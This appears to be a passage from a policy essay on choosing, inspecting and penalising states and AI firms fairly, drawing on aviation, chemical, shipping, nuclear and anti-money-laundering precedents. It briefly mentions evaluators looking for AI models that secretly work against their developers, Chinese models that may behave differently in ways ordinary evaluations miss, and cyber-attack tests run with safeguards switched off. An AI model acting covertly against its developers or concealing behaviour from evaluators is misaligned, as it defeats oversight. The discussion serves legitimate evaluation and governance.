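| Set up a national regulator | Several years | Another country's institute can run the tests in the meantime |

Stauffacher would make common reporting formats and documentation standards permanently voluntary. Requiring them after a delay seems better, because reports are hard to compare unless everyone eventually uses the same format. The Illinois law already delays its audits by a year, but that delay applies to frontier developers, where it is riskier because an audit may be the only way to discover that a company has faked its tests.

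The ozone treaty gave poorer countries more time to comply, but for AI safety duties that cannot wait, they will need money instead. This need not be expensive. If a full set of tests costs $2 million and developers in poorer countries train ten models a year that need it, a fund could pay for all of them with $60 million over three years, a quarter of what the ozone fund had in its first three years. Donors should pay before the duty begins. The ozone treaty protects a country from proceedings when the aid fails to arrive, but an AI treaty could not safely copy that clause, because a dangerous model might go untested while governments argued about funding.

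## Choosing whom to inspect and review

A universal duty can still burden only a few states or firms if inspectors check only those few. Most inspectorates lack the resources to check everyone thoroughly, so someone has to choose, and those chosen will wonder why they were singled out. Regimes have addressed this suspicion by reviewing everyone, selecting partly at random, or selecting according to a published measure of risk.

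### How aviation came to audit every state

In January 1990, a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel while waiting to land in New York and crashed, killing 73 people. Two years later, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began assessing whether foreign governments supervised their airlines to the minimum standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. The FAA assessed only countries whose airlines flew to the United States or wanted to. If a country failed, its airlines could not add US routes.

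The United States had a good reason to choose these countries, since their planes carried American passengers and flew over American homes. But American officials were judging their foreign counterparts by international standards, and nobody was assessing the FAA in return. A government that failed the assessment could easily suspect a commercial motive, because its airlines competed with American ones.

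ICAO started its own assessments in 1996. They were voluntary and confidential, so a government had less reason to request one if it had problems to hide. In 1998 ICAO's members agreed to mandatory audits of every state, starting in January 1999. By 2004 auditors had visited about 180 countries and asked each government the same questions. They also audited the United States in 2007.

Universal review gave other governments a second opinion to compare with the FAA's, but it didn't replace the American scheme. The FAA still runs its own assessments, and it downgraded Mexico's safety rating in 2021 and didn't restore it for more than two years.

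ICAO's first round of audits took more than five years, and a country's safety oversight can collapse much faster. Since 2013 ICAO has collected safety data from all its members continuously and used risk to help decide which of them to visit. Every state still has to answer ICAO's questions, but ICAO no longer visits them all the same number of times.

### Human rights reviews before and after 2006

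The 53 member states of the UN Commission on Human Rights decided which countries it would criticise. Governments with terrible human rights records won seats, and Libya chaired the Commission in 2003. Two years later, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan complained that states were joining to protect themselves from criticism or to criticise others. In 2006 the General Assembly replaced the Commission with the Human Rights Council and told it to review every UN member, a process called the Universal Periodic Review.

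Each state comes up for review about every four and a half years. The government writes a report on itself, and the UN's human rights office adds two summaries, one of UN bodies' findings and one of submissions from campaign groups and others. Any UN member can then question the government and make recommendations during a three-and-a-half-hour session in Geneva. The government accepts each recommendation or merely "notes" it. The Council drew lots to set the order of the first round, so going first implied nothing about a country's record.

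The old Commission was probably less biased than its reputation suggests. *The Politics of Shame* (2006), by James Lebovic and Erik Voeten, uses statistical models to examine which countries the Commission targeted from 1977 to 2001 and how severely it acted against them. After the Cold War, these decisions depended more on a country's actual abuses and less on political factors, such as its power, its political ties and whether it had a seat on the Commission. However, the data end before Libya's year as chair, and any measure of abuse depends on what outsiders can find out.

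Political bias also persisted after the change to universal review. Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten (2018) analysed tens of thousands of recommendations from the new process. Since every state is reviewed and any state can speak, they could compare what different governments said to the same country. Governments were gentler with their strategic partners, but those partners were more likely to accept their criticism than similar criticism from governments with weaker ties.

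*Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime* (2022), by Terman and Joshua Byun, found that states tend to confront their rivals on sensitive issues that threaten a government's power and legitimacy, and to raise safer topics with partners. For example, a state might question a rival about its political prisoners and a partner about its schools.

We can't tell from these studies whether the new process is less political overall, because Lebovic and Voeten measured which countries the Commission chose to pursue, whereas the later studies measured what governments say once a review is under way. Universal review removes bias in choosing countries almost by definition, but governments can still be biased in what they say during a review. ICAO's auditors have less opportunity for this because they work from a standard list of questions, so an AI regime that reviewed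 everyone should probably send technical staff with a fixed list instead of diplomats.

The Council also kept some of the old selectivity. It can still pass resolutions about a single country, and its permanent agenda has an item on Israel's conduct in the occupied territories but none on any other country's conduct. A universal review also depends on states attending. Israel missed its session in January 2013 but attended one later that year, and the United States missed its session in November 2025.

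### Drawing chemical plants at random

Thousands of ordinary factories make chemicals with equipment that could also produce ingredients for weapons. The OPCW, the inspectorate of the Chemical Weapons Convention, visits plants that handle the most dangerous chemicals more systematically. For the large remaining group of "other chemical production facilities", it chooses partly by lot:

1. Each member declares its plant sites that make more than 200 tonnes a year of certain organic chemicals. The limit is 30 tonnes for a plant making one that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, which are common in chemical weapons.
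2. OPCW staff identify the sites eligible for inspection, which are broadly those above 200 tonnes.
3. They give each site a weight. The convention allows three considerations: a fair geographical spread, what the OPCW knows about the site, and proposals from member states. Members had still not agreed how to use the proposals when the OPCW revised its method in 2007.
4. A computer makes a weighted random draw. In practice it has first drawn a country and then a site there.
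5. The draw has to respect two limits. No site can have more than two inspections a year. No country can have more than three inspections plus 5 per cent of its declared sites, or more than 20 if that is lower. (The country limit also counts inspections of plants that make some less dangerous listed chemicals.)

Factory managers have no reason to take an inspection as an accusation, and the OPCW's director can't quietly spare a friendly country. The drawback is that inspectors spend much of their time at harmless factories. A government that suspects a particular site can request a challenge inspection instead.

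The country limit doesn't single out any country, but it gives each factory in a large chemical industry a much smaller chance of being inspected. A country with 20 declared sites can have up to four inspections a year, or one for every five sites, while a country with 1,000 sites can have at most 20, or one for every fifty. The practical justification is that a few big producers would otherwise take up much of the budget. A similar limit in an AI treaty would mainly protect the United States.

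### The ship-flag formula

A ship flies the flag of the country that registers it, and that country is responsible for its safety. Some countries do this job badly, so inspectors in other countries' ports board foreign ships and detain those with serious defects. The Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU) coordinates these inspections across Europe and in Canada. Every year it puts flags on a white, grey or black list according to how often their ships were detained over the previous three years.

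Paris MoU's *Explanatory note* (2026) gives the formula. N is the number of inspections, p is the acceptable share of detentions, which the members have set at 7 per cent, and z is 1.645, which corresponds to 95 per cent confidence:

Black-list limit = N × p + 0.5 + z × √(N × p × (1 − p))

White-list limit = N × p − 0.5 − z × √(N × p × (1 − p))

A flag goes on the black list if it has more detentions than the first limit and on the white list if it has fewer than the second. The first term, N × p, is the expected number of detentions for a flag exactly at the norm. The square root measures how far chance alone would typically move that number, and the 0.5 is a small correction because detentions come in whole numbers.

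Take a flag with 100 inspections:

- Expected detentions: 100 × 0.07 = 7
- Allowance for luck: 1.645 × √(100 × 0.07 × 0.93) = 1.645 × 2.55 = 4.2
- Black-list limit: 7 + 0.5 + 4.2 = 11.7
- White-list limit: 7 − 0.5 − 4.2 = 2.3

Twelve detentions therefore put the flag on the black list, and two or fewer put it on the white list. A larger fleet gets a smaller allowance in percentage terms, because luck matters less over many inspections:

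| Inspections in three years | White | Grey | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 detentions | 1 to 6 | 7 or more (14%) |
| 100 | 0 to 2 | 3 to 11 | 12 or more (12%) |
| 1,000 | 0 to 56 | 57 to 83 | 84 or more (8.4%) |

Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) has 40 flags on the white list, 19 on the grey and 10 on the black. Panama had 338 detentions, more than any other flag, but it is on the white list because it also had 5,731 inspections. Cameroon is at the bottom, with 44 detentions in 138 inspections, nearly three times its limit of 15. Of the flags not on the black list, Tunisia came closest to it. It had five detentions in 31 inspections, just under its unrounded limit of 5.007, and would be on the black list if it had had the same number of detentions in 30 inspections.

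Inspectors use the lists to help decide which ships to board next. A European Union document includes the lists in the risk profile for targeting ships, along with factors such as a ship's age, type and operating company. A well-kept ship under a poorly rated flag therefore gets some extra attention that it doesn't deserve, though its own record counts too.

All ten black-listed flags belong to developing countries, among them Togo, Vanuatu and Tanzania. Detentions are a relevant reason to treat flags differently, though the result could look like discrimination in effect. The formula also applies to the Paris MoU members that wrote it, and two of them, Latvia and Lithuania, are on the grey list. China and the United States are next to each other on the white list. A flag can also leave the black list, because bad years drop out of the calculation after three years.

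White-listed flags are no longer always significantly better than average, although the explanatory note describes them that way. The listed flags together had 1,937 detentions in 49,319 inspections, or just under 4 per cent. Panama's rate is 5.9 per cent, which is worse than that average but far enough below the 7 per cent norm for Panama to be on the white list. An advantage of a fixed norm is that every flag could eventually pass.

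The method has weaknesses. A flag whose true detention rate is exactly 7 per cent has roughly a 5 per cent chance of landing on the black list by chance. Inspectors also don't choose ships at random, so a flag's detention rate may not represent its whole fleet. And the formula applies only to flags with at least 30 inspections, because fewer inspections provide too little evidence. But anyone with a calculator can check whether the Paris MoU has put a flag on the right list.

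### The dispute over the state-level concept

Nuclear inspectors can't do the same calculation because they have no useful equivalent of a detention rate. They very rarely catch a country diverting uranium, and governments hide the most serious cases.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) used to decide how much to inspect a country mainly by the type and amount of nuclear material it declared. This was fairly objective, but it meant that inspectors spent much of their time in countries such as Canada, Germany and Japan, which had large civilian nuclear industries. Meanwhile, Iraq worked secretly on a bomb, partly at a site that inspectors regularly visited. Inspectors learned how far Iraq had got only after the 1991 Gulf War.

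The agency then began to look at each country as a whole, an approach it calls the state-level concept. Its analysts work out the ways a country could get material for a bomb and how long each would take. They then plan inspections around the steps that matter most, so two countries with identical reactors can get different inspections.

Russia led a campaign against this from about 2012, and other governments, including some with no nuclear weapons, shared its doubts. They feared that a judgement about a whole state would be subjective, and that officials would be easier on friendly governments than on unfriendly ones. Russia also objected to the use of intelligence supplied by other governments. The United States can supply much more of it than most countries, so inspections could fall more heavily on its rivals. Some critics may have wanted weaker inspections, but the worry about bias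 was reasonable.

The IAEA answered with a paper in 2013 and a longer one in 2014. The agency said it would use only six factors to distinguish between states: the type of inspection agreement in force and what the agency has concluded under it; the state's nuclear facilities and technical abilities; the quality of its system for tracking nuclear material; whether methods such as remote monitoring would work there; how well it cooperates; and the agency's experience of inspecting it. A state's politics and alliances are not among them. The agency's board took note of the longer paper in September 2014, and the dispute mostly died down.

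This is a reasonable compromise, but it reassures outsiders less than the ship formula does, because someone has to judge "how well it cooperates" and the agency doesn't publish how it weighs the six factors for each country. However, inspectors missed Iraq's programme because they followed a purely mechanical rule.

AI developers are more like states with nuclear programmes than like ships. Suppose an inspectorate wanted to rank developers by how often their models failed a safety test, and each developer submitted six models a year. Collecting the 30 results that the Paris MoU requires to rank a flag would take five years, and by then the early results would be weak evidence about current models. An AI inspectorate will therefore have to use some judgement or review everyone.

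### Which AI models governments test

Two of the main government testers, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), depend largely on developers' willingness to share models before release. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, notes that CAISI works through voluntary agreements. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to share early versions of their models with the US government, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. OpenAI and Anthropic had made agreements in 2024.

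The two institutes have published evaluations of these models, among others:

| Published | Model | Developer's country | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | United States | Both |
| December 2024 | OpenAI o1 | United States | Both |
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1 and V3.1 | China | CAISI |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | China | CAISI |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | CAISI |
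| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | China | AISI |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | China | Both |

The institutes, then under earlier names, tested the two American models before release with the developers' cooperation. CAISI tested the Chinese models after release. It still tests American models, but the public usually learns the results from the developer's documents, if at all. For Chinese models, CAISI publishes a government report with scores and a press notice, whether or not the developer agrees.

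The choice of Chinese models was deliberate. President Trump's AI Action Plan had called for such evaluations in July 2025, and CAISI's first DeepSeek report called Chinese models "adversary AI", according to South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2025). NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, said the models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption.

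CAISI treats companies differently by nationality, with some justification. American companies already let CAISI see their models before release, and Chinese companies don't, so testing Chinese models after release fills a gap. That explains why CAISI tests Chinese models, but not why it publishes more about them than about American ones.

The tests are fairer than the choice of whom to test. To evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) chose nine benchmarks in five areas before it saw the results. It gave all the models comparable computing budgets and similar software for carrying out tasks. It then estimated one ability score for each model, much as exam boards compare students who have answered different questions. A model's chance of solving a task depends on its ability minus the task's difficulty.

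DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, against 999 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times DeepSeek's. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek was about eight months behind. It also reported that DeepSeek was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, a finding it would probably have left out if it only wanted to make Chinese models look bad.

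DeepSeek's own benchmarks put its model only about two months behind. Outsiders can't fully check some of CAISI's benchmarks, because it keeps the questions private so that developers can't train their models on them. This is sensible, but DeepSeek has to trust an agency of a rival government. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda, and notes that an independent index shows a steady gap where CAISI shows a widening one. Dagens PS's *Kinas AI-utvecklare knappar in*, citing the Financial Times, reports that AISI found Chinese developers only about four months behind in some cases. AISI tested cyber ability, so the figures don't contradict each other, but whoever chooses the tests has a lot of influence over the result.

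Some tests apply mainly to one country's models, even when every model takes them. In its report on Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI measured how often models agreed with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. Kimi did so about 26 per cent of the time in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. CAISI gave GPT-5 the same test but ran no matching test for the American government's talking points, on which GPT-5 might have done worse.

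*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) has a similar gap. It found Kimi well behind the best American models. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the strongest American models reached 28.5. Kimi finished the attack once in ten attempts, and the two best American models did so six and seven times. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, which is the right way to compare abilities. They also found that Kimi's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. But the report doesn't show how well the American safeguards work when they are on, so readers can't tell whether Kimi's are unusually weak.

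Some Americans want to go further and single out Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) treats Chinese open-weight models as a separate risk and compares them to Huawei's telecoms equipment. It warns that they can behave differently in ways ordinary evaluations may miss. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release, according to a Chinese translation on the site Huxiu. The translation's editor replies that such claims of security threats are used mainly to lobby for action against China.

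The 72-hour idea would be useful if it covered every model above some level of capability. A hospital about to install a model needs to know the model's weaknesses, wherever it was made. If Chinese models are more likely to contain hidden flaws, a test of all such models would show it more convincingly than a test that only Chinese models had to take.

The US government has been less open about how it reviews models before release. In August it finished a framework for vetting them, but *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that it planned to show the details only to selected companies. Other companies could then struggle to decide whether to take part, as Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* notes. A government can justify keeping test questions secret, but not the rule for choosing which models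 to test. CAISI names most of its benchmarks but keeps the contents of some private.

### Audits and evaluators for every frontier developer

If there are only a few frontier developers, a regime may not need to choose among them. Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories and suggests that the government could assess them faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. It was commenting on a proposal to require CAISI testing before a model's release, though a developer could release the model if CAISI missed its deadline. If CAISI were short of staff, it would have to choose which models to finish testing in time.

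The annual audits in the Illinois law will cover every large frontier developer, so no company can complain of being singled out, provided the threshold for a large developer is fair. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, has two levels of scrutiny. As introduced in July, it would require annual audits of whether large developers follow their own safety plans, according to amuseonx, in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. Licensed assessors would also judge whether the plans are good enough, but only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The commentator worries that a handful of licensed assessors could become a bottleneck, and notes that the bill would require a government watchdog to check the market for this every year.

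Even if a regime reviews every developer, it must still decide who does the reviewing. The White House accord calls for an outside evaluator, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common auditor or testing method. Google's auditor could therefore pass a safeguard that OpenAI's would fail. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would require each frontier developer to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator and publish the review. Anthropic also proposes a system for rating and assigning evaluators, to stop companies from choosing a lenient one, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Under the draft bill it later shared with Congress, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours (Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety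 Bill* (2026)).

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, then went beyond occasional reviews by proposing that every frontier company host a permanent team of outside evaluators with employee-like access. They would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei cites bank supervisors, who sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally, and in November *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) made it one of five principles for legislation.

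OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same promise in September. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four outside groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models could secretly work against their developers. METR will study the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Transluce will spend six weeks assessing how good OpenAI's own alignment tests are.

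In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi argues that this is much less than employee-like access. The evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, they can talk only to certain staff, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said the terms would make it easy to hide things. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi says that Anthropic has also given less than full access, partly because companies want to protect their intellectual property.

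Voluntary schemes also leave some developers unreviewed. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer took part in METR's review of internal AI use early in 2026. When review is voluntary, the most open companies take the most criticism, and a careless rival can look better because nobody has reviewed it. A legal duty on every frontier developer to admit evaluators would fix this. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asked for mandatory testing above a compute threshold, with protection against political favouritism if the government can block a model.

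Random selection would be useful once evaluators are inside a laboratory. Suppose the laboratory trains 200 versions of its models in a year, ten of them have a dangerous flaw, and evaluators have time to test 20. If the laboratory chooses the 20, it can steer evaluators away from the flawed ones. If evaluators choose at random, they have about a two-in-three chance of testing at least one flawed version, and the laboratory can't know in advance which versions to clean up. Evaluators should still be free to add any version that looks suspicious.

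An international version would have to put evaluators inside both Anthropic and Moonshot, and neither government would want the other to choose them. The treaty's officials could keep a list of qualified evaluators, let each government remove a few names, and draw each team by lot from the rest. China could then exclude a group it suspects of working with American intelligence, but Moonshot couldn't choose a lenient evaluator.

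Rivals have accepted something like this before. Wasil and colleagues describe how the START I treaty let the United States and the Soviet Union keep inspectors permanently at certain missile facilities, where they could check any vehicle or container large enough to hold a banned item. Those inspectors could work at the factory gate without seeing how the missiles worked. An AI evaluator, however, has to see training methods and internal tests, which are what a laboratory most wants to keep from its competitors.

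## Naming and penalising particular states and firms

Inspectors will sooner or later find someone breaking the rules, and a regime then has to name and penalise the offender. A penalty can be for conduct, meaning what a state or firm has done, or for origin, meaning where it comes from. If a treaty fined Moonshot for publishing an untested model, and would have fined Meta for the same thing, the fine would be a penalty for conduct. If the treaty banned Moonshot's models because the company is in Beijing, the ban would be a penalty for origin, and Moonshot could escape it only by moving.

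Real measures often mix the two, and governments nearly always describe theirs as a response to conduct. Four questions help to check that description:

1. What conduct does the accuser allege?
2. What evidence is public?
3. Has the accuser treated others who did the same thing alike?
4. Who decides appeals?

### From a list of outsiders to a common evaluation

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up in 1989, writes the international rules against money laundering. In June 2000 it published a list of 15 "non-cooperative countries and territories", including the Bahamas, Israel, Liechtenstein, Nauru, the Philippines and Russia. It added eight more in 2001. FATF had published 25 criteria for judging conduct, such as excessive bank secrecy and refusal to help foreign investigators, but it applied them only to non-members. Its members, mostly rich countries, reviewed one another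 under a separate procedure, which also put some pressure on them. In 2000 FATF threatened to suspend Austria over its anonymous savings accounts, and Austria abolished them.

The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, whose members include nearly every country, were uneasy about judging countries outside FATF differently from its members. In 2002 they agreed with FATF on a common method for assessing all countries, and FATF stopped adding names to the old list. It removed the last country in 2006.

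FATF and its regional partners now evaluate more than 200 countries and territories, including FATF's own members. Assessors rate each one on 40 recommendations, which mostly concern its laws, and on 11 outcomes, which concern how well the laws work. FATF's *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions* explains how a country gets onto the "grey list" and off it again:

1. The country qualifies for review, for example by falling well short on at least 20 of the 40 recommendations, or by getting the lowest rating on at least six of the 11 outcomes. A member can also nominate a country because of a specific risk.
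2. A country with poor results has a year to improve before FATF formally reviews it.
3. If it hasn't improved enough, FATF draws up an action plan with the government, which must commit itself to the plan at a high political level. The country then goes on the grey list.
4. It reports on its progress to a regional group, and can discuss the group's analysis face to face before FATF's members meet.
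5. Once it has completed all or nearly all of the plan, FATF sends a team to check that the reforms are real and likely to last.
6. If the visit goes well, FATF's members can remove the country. They decide by consensus, according to Uganda's financial intelligence agency, FIA (2025).

allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026) reports that Côte d'Ivoire was on the FATF grey list from October 2024 to October 2026.

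FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) listed 22 jurisdictions in June 2026. On 30 October FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco and added none, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026). That leaves 18 on the grey list: Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, the British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam and Yemen. A separate "black list" for the most serious cases still contains Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. FATF calls for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, but so far it calls only for extra checks on business with Myanmar.

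Many banks become more cautious about grey-listed countries even though FATF doesn't tell banks to avoid them. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021) that a listing reduces the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 per cent of its GDP. An AI regime could therefore do careless developers a lot of damage by publishing their names, even without a formal penalty.

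### Are weak states easier to list?

Critics say that FATF lists weak states more readily than rich ones. Of the 18 on the grey list, only Kuwait and the British Virgin Islands are rich, and none of the 18 has its own seat at FATF. But FATF has also grey-listed members, including Iceland in 2019, Turkey in 2021 and South Africa in 2023.

Poor countries also do worse in FATF's public evaluations. Its president, Giles Thomson, said in October that 84 per cent of the outcomes assessed in the least developed countries were rated low, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. A country with few trained investigators can fail without having done anything to help criminals, so a listing partly penalises it for being poor.

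Another problem is that the thresholds depend on the number of failures, not on how much dirty money gets through each one. In its 2016 evaluation, the United States got the lowest rating for preventing criminals from hiding behind companies, a serious weakness in such a large financial centre, but it did well enough in other areas to stay off the list. FATF adopted a new US evaluation in October and plans to publish it in December. An AI regime that only counted breaches would have the same flaw, because a start-up with ten late reports would rank worse than a large laboratory that had let someone steal its best model.

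Politics can influence listing decisions more when members use their judgement. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but has not put Russia on either of its current lists, despite repeated requests from Ukraine, reportedly because members such as China and India objected. A country that thinks its listing is unfair cannot appeal to an outside body, since the members that listed it also decide when to remove it.

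FATF has revised its criteria to address some of these complaints. Among countries with poor results, it will give priority to its own members, high-income countries and those with more than $10 billion in financial assets, ThePrint reports. It will usually spare the least developed countries unless they pose a significant risk, and may give those it does review two years to improve instead of one. The changes apply from the next round of assessments, Wiles notes. These distinctions are sensible because money launderers can do more with a large financial centre than with a small one.

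### Kadi and the right to be heard

The UN Security Council also names people and companies, and every UN member must then freeze their assets. It imposed sanctions on the Taliban in 1999 and later extended them to al-Qaida. A committee of all 15 Council members chooses the names by consensus. In October 2001 the committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom the United States suspected of financing al-Qaida, and the European Union froze his assets. Nobody had shown Kadi the evidence or given him a hearing, and only the committee that had listed him could take him off the list.

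Kadi sued the EU. A lower court held that it had almost no power to review a measure implementing a Security Council decision, but on 3 September 2008 the European Court of Justice disagreed. It said it could not review the Council's resolution but could review the EU regulation implementing it, since all EU law must respect fundamental rights. The regulation had breached Kadi's rights to be heard, to effective review by a court and to property. The judges accepted that the EU could not warn people before freezing their assets, because they would move the money, but found that it could have told Kadi the reasons afterwards and never did.

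The Court gave the EU three months to fix the problem. The EU sent Kadi a short summary of reasons and kept him on its list, so he sued again. In 2013 he won the final appeal. The Court held that at least one of the stated reasons had to rest on evidence, and that the EU had not produced any.

These rulings put European governments in a difficult position, since they still had to freeze the assets of anyone the Council listed. Partly in response to such cases, the Council created an ombudsperson in December 2009. The ombudsperson collects information from governments, talks to the person who wants to leave the list and recommends whether to remove them. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove someone has taken effect after 60 days unless all 15 committee members agree to keep the name or one of them refers the case to the full Council.

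By about 2021, the ombudsperson process had completed 88 cases. Sixty-five requests had succeeded, and 60 people, including Kadi in October 2012, and 28 organisations had come off the list. The success rate of about three in four suggests that many people would have stayed on the list much too long without an independent reviewer. It doesn't prove that most of the original listings were wrong, because the ombudsperson asks whether there is good reason to keep a name now, and people with strong cases are the most likely to apply.

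The ombudsperson covers only the list for al-Qaida and Islamic State. People under the Council's other sanctions, such as those on North Korea, have to use a weaker office that mainly forwards requests. The ombudsperson also can't act when a powerful state keeps someone off the list who belongs on it. China blocked the listing of the Pakistani militant leader Masood Azhar for about ten years, until 2019.

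### Xiaomi's win in an American court

On 14 January 2021, six days before President Trump's first term ended, the US Defense Department listed the phone maker Xiaomi as a "Communist Chinese military company". The listing would have required Americans to stop buying Xiaomi's shares and eventually sell those they owned. It relied on a 1998 law that let the president use emergency economic powers against such companies (DLA Piper, 2026).

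Xiaomi sued, and in March a federal judge, Rudolph Contreras, suspended the ban while the case continued. The department had based the listing mainly on Xiaomi's investment in 5G and AI and on a Chinese state award for entrepreneurs given to its founder, Lei Jun. Contreras pointed out that both technologies were becoming standard in consumer electronics and that hundreds of other entrepreneurs had received the award. He also doubted that national security required the ban, because the department had not used the law for about two decades. In May the Biden administration agreed to drop the listing.

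A Chinese company had beaten the US government in an American court on a matter of national security, which is good evidence that the right to appeal was real, although the government's case was unusually weak. In 2025 a federal court upheld listings of the drone maker DJI and the sensor maker Hesai under a later law. In DJI's case, the judge rejected some of the Defense Department's reasons but found the others sufficient.

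In June 2026 the department added two major AI developers, Alibaba and Baidu, to the newer list, which bars them from American military contracts, according to NPR's *China hits back at U.S. sanctions restricting its exports to American defense* (2026). Baidu called the suggestion that it is a military company "totally baseless". The public notice from the Department of Defense (2026) does state grounds that a company can at least dispute, such as the claim that the security company Qihoo 360 is affiliated with a Chinese ministry.

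The timing is harder to defend. Bloomberg's *US Briefly Names Alibaba, Baidu as Firms Aiding China’s Military* (2026) reports that in February the department posted a list that included Alibaba and Baidu, then withdrew it minutes later without explanation. Analysts said that reposting it would be a show of strength before Trump's planned meeting with Xi. If the companies were helping the Chinese military in June, they were presumably doing so in February, and a listing that depends on the timing of diplomatic meetings looks more like bargaining than enforcement.

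### Six companies and the charge of distillation

In September 2026, three American security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale (NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but object to how the six companies allegedly obtained the models' outputs. They say the companies evaded regional restrictions through a grey market of resellers, broke the American developers' terms of use, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of engineers. According to the advisory, the companies extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words), probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

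For DeepSeek and Moonshot, the agencies list the American models involved but provide no logs or account records that an outsider could check. The advisory says that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled a group of models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to train its R1 and V3 models. That can't be right as written, because DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, and a mistake about dates doesn't make the main accusation false. But DeepSeek would probably have pointed out the mistake if the agencies had shown it a draft.

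According to Lawfare, Anthropic said that Chinese laboratories had generated 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries. These claims are fairly specific, but they come from American competitors of the accused companies.

At least one American company has done something similar. Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models (Engadget, *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns to copy American*, 2026). The advisory lists xAI's Grok among the models that Chinese companies copied. xAI may have taken much less than Moonshot did, or taken it without false accounts, and either difference would matter. But no American agency has published a comparable finding about xAI, so outsiders can't tell.

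China's commerce ministry says that many American companies have distilled Chinese models, according to China Daily's *China calls on US to stop threatening sanctions against AI firms* (2026). This is a weaker comparison because DeepSeek, for example, published R1 under a licence that expressly allows distillation.

An advisory imposes no legal penalty, so the six companies have no obvious decision to appeal against. But it can still do harm, because the agencies recommend that American developers subtly alter their models' answers to users they suspect of malicious distillation. A university researcher suspected by mistake would get worse answers and might never find out why.

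### The order against DeepSeek

The US Department of Homeland Security's Exclusion and Removal Order #2026-01 names only one company, DeepSeek. The department issued it on 24 July and published it on 20 October, according to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). Federal civilian agencies must remove DeepSeek's products and other companies' products built on them, and may not buy more. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes that private companies and individuals can still use them. China's commerce ministry protested against the order in October. Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) describes the order more broadly, as one to stop using AI "from Chinese companies".

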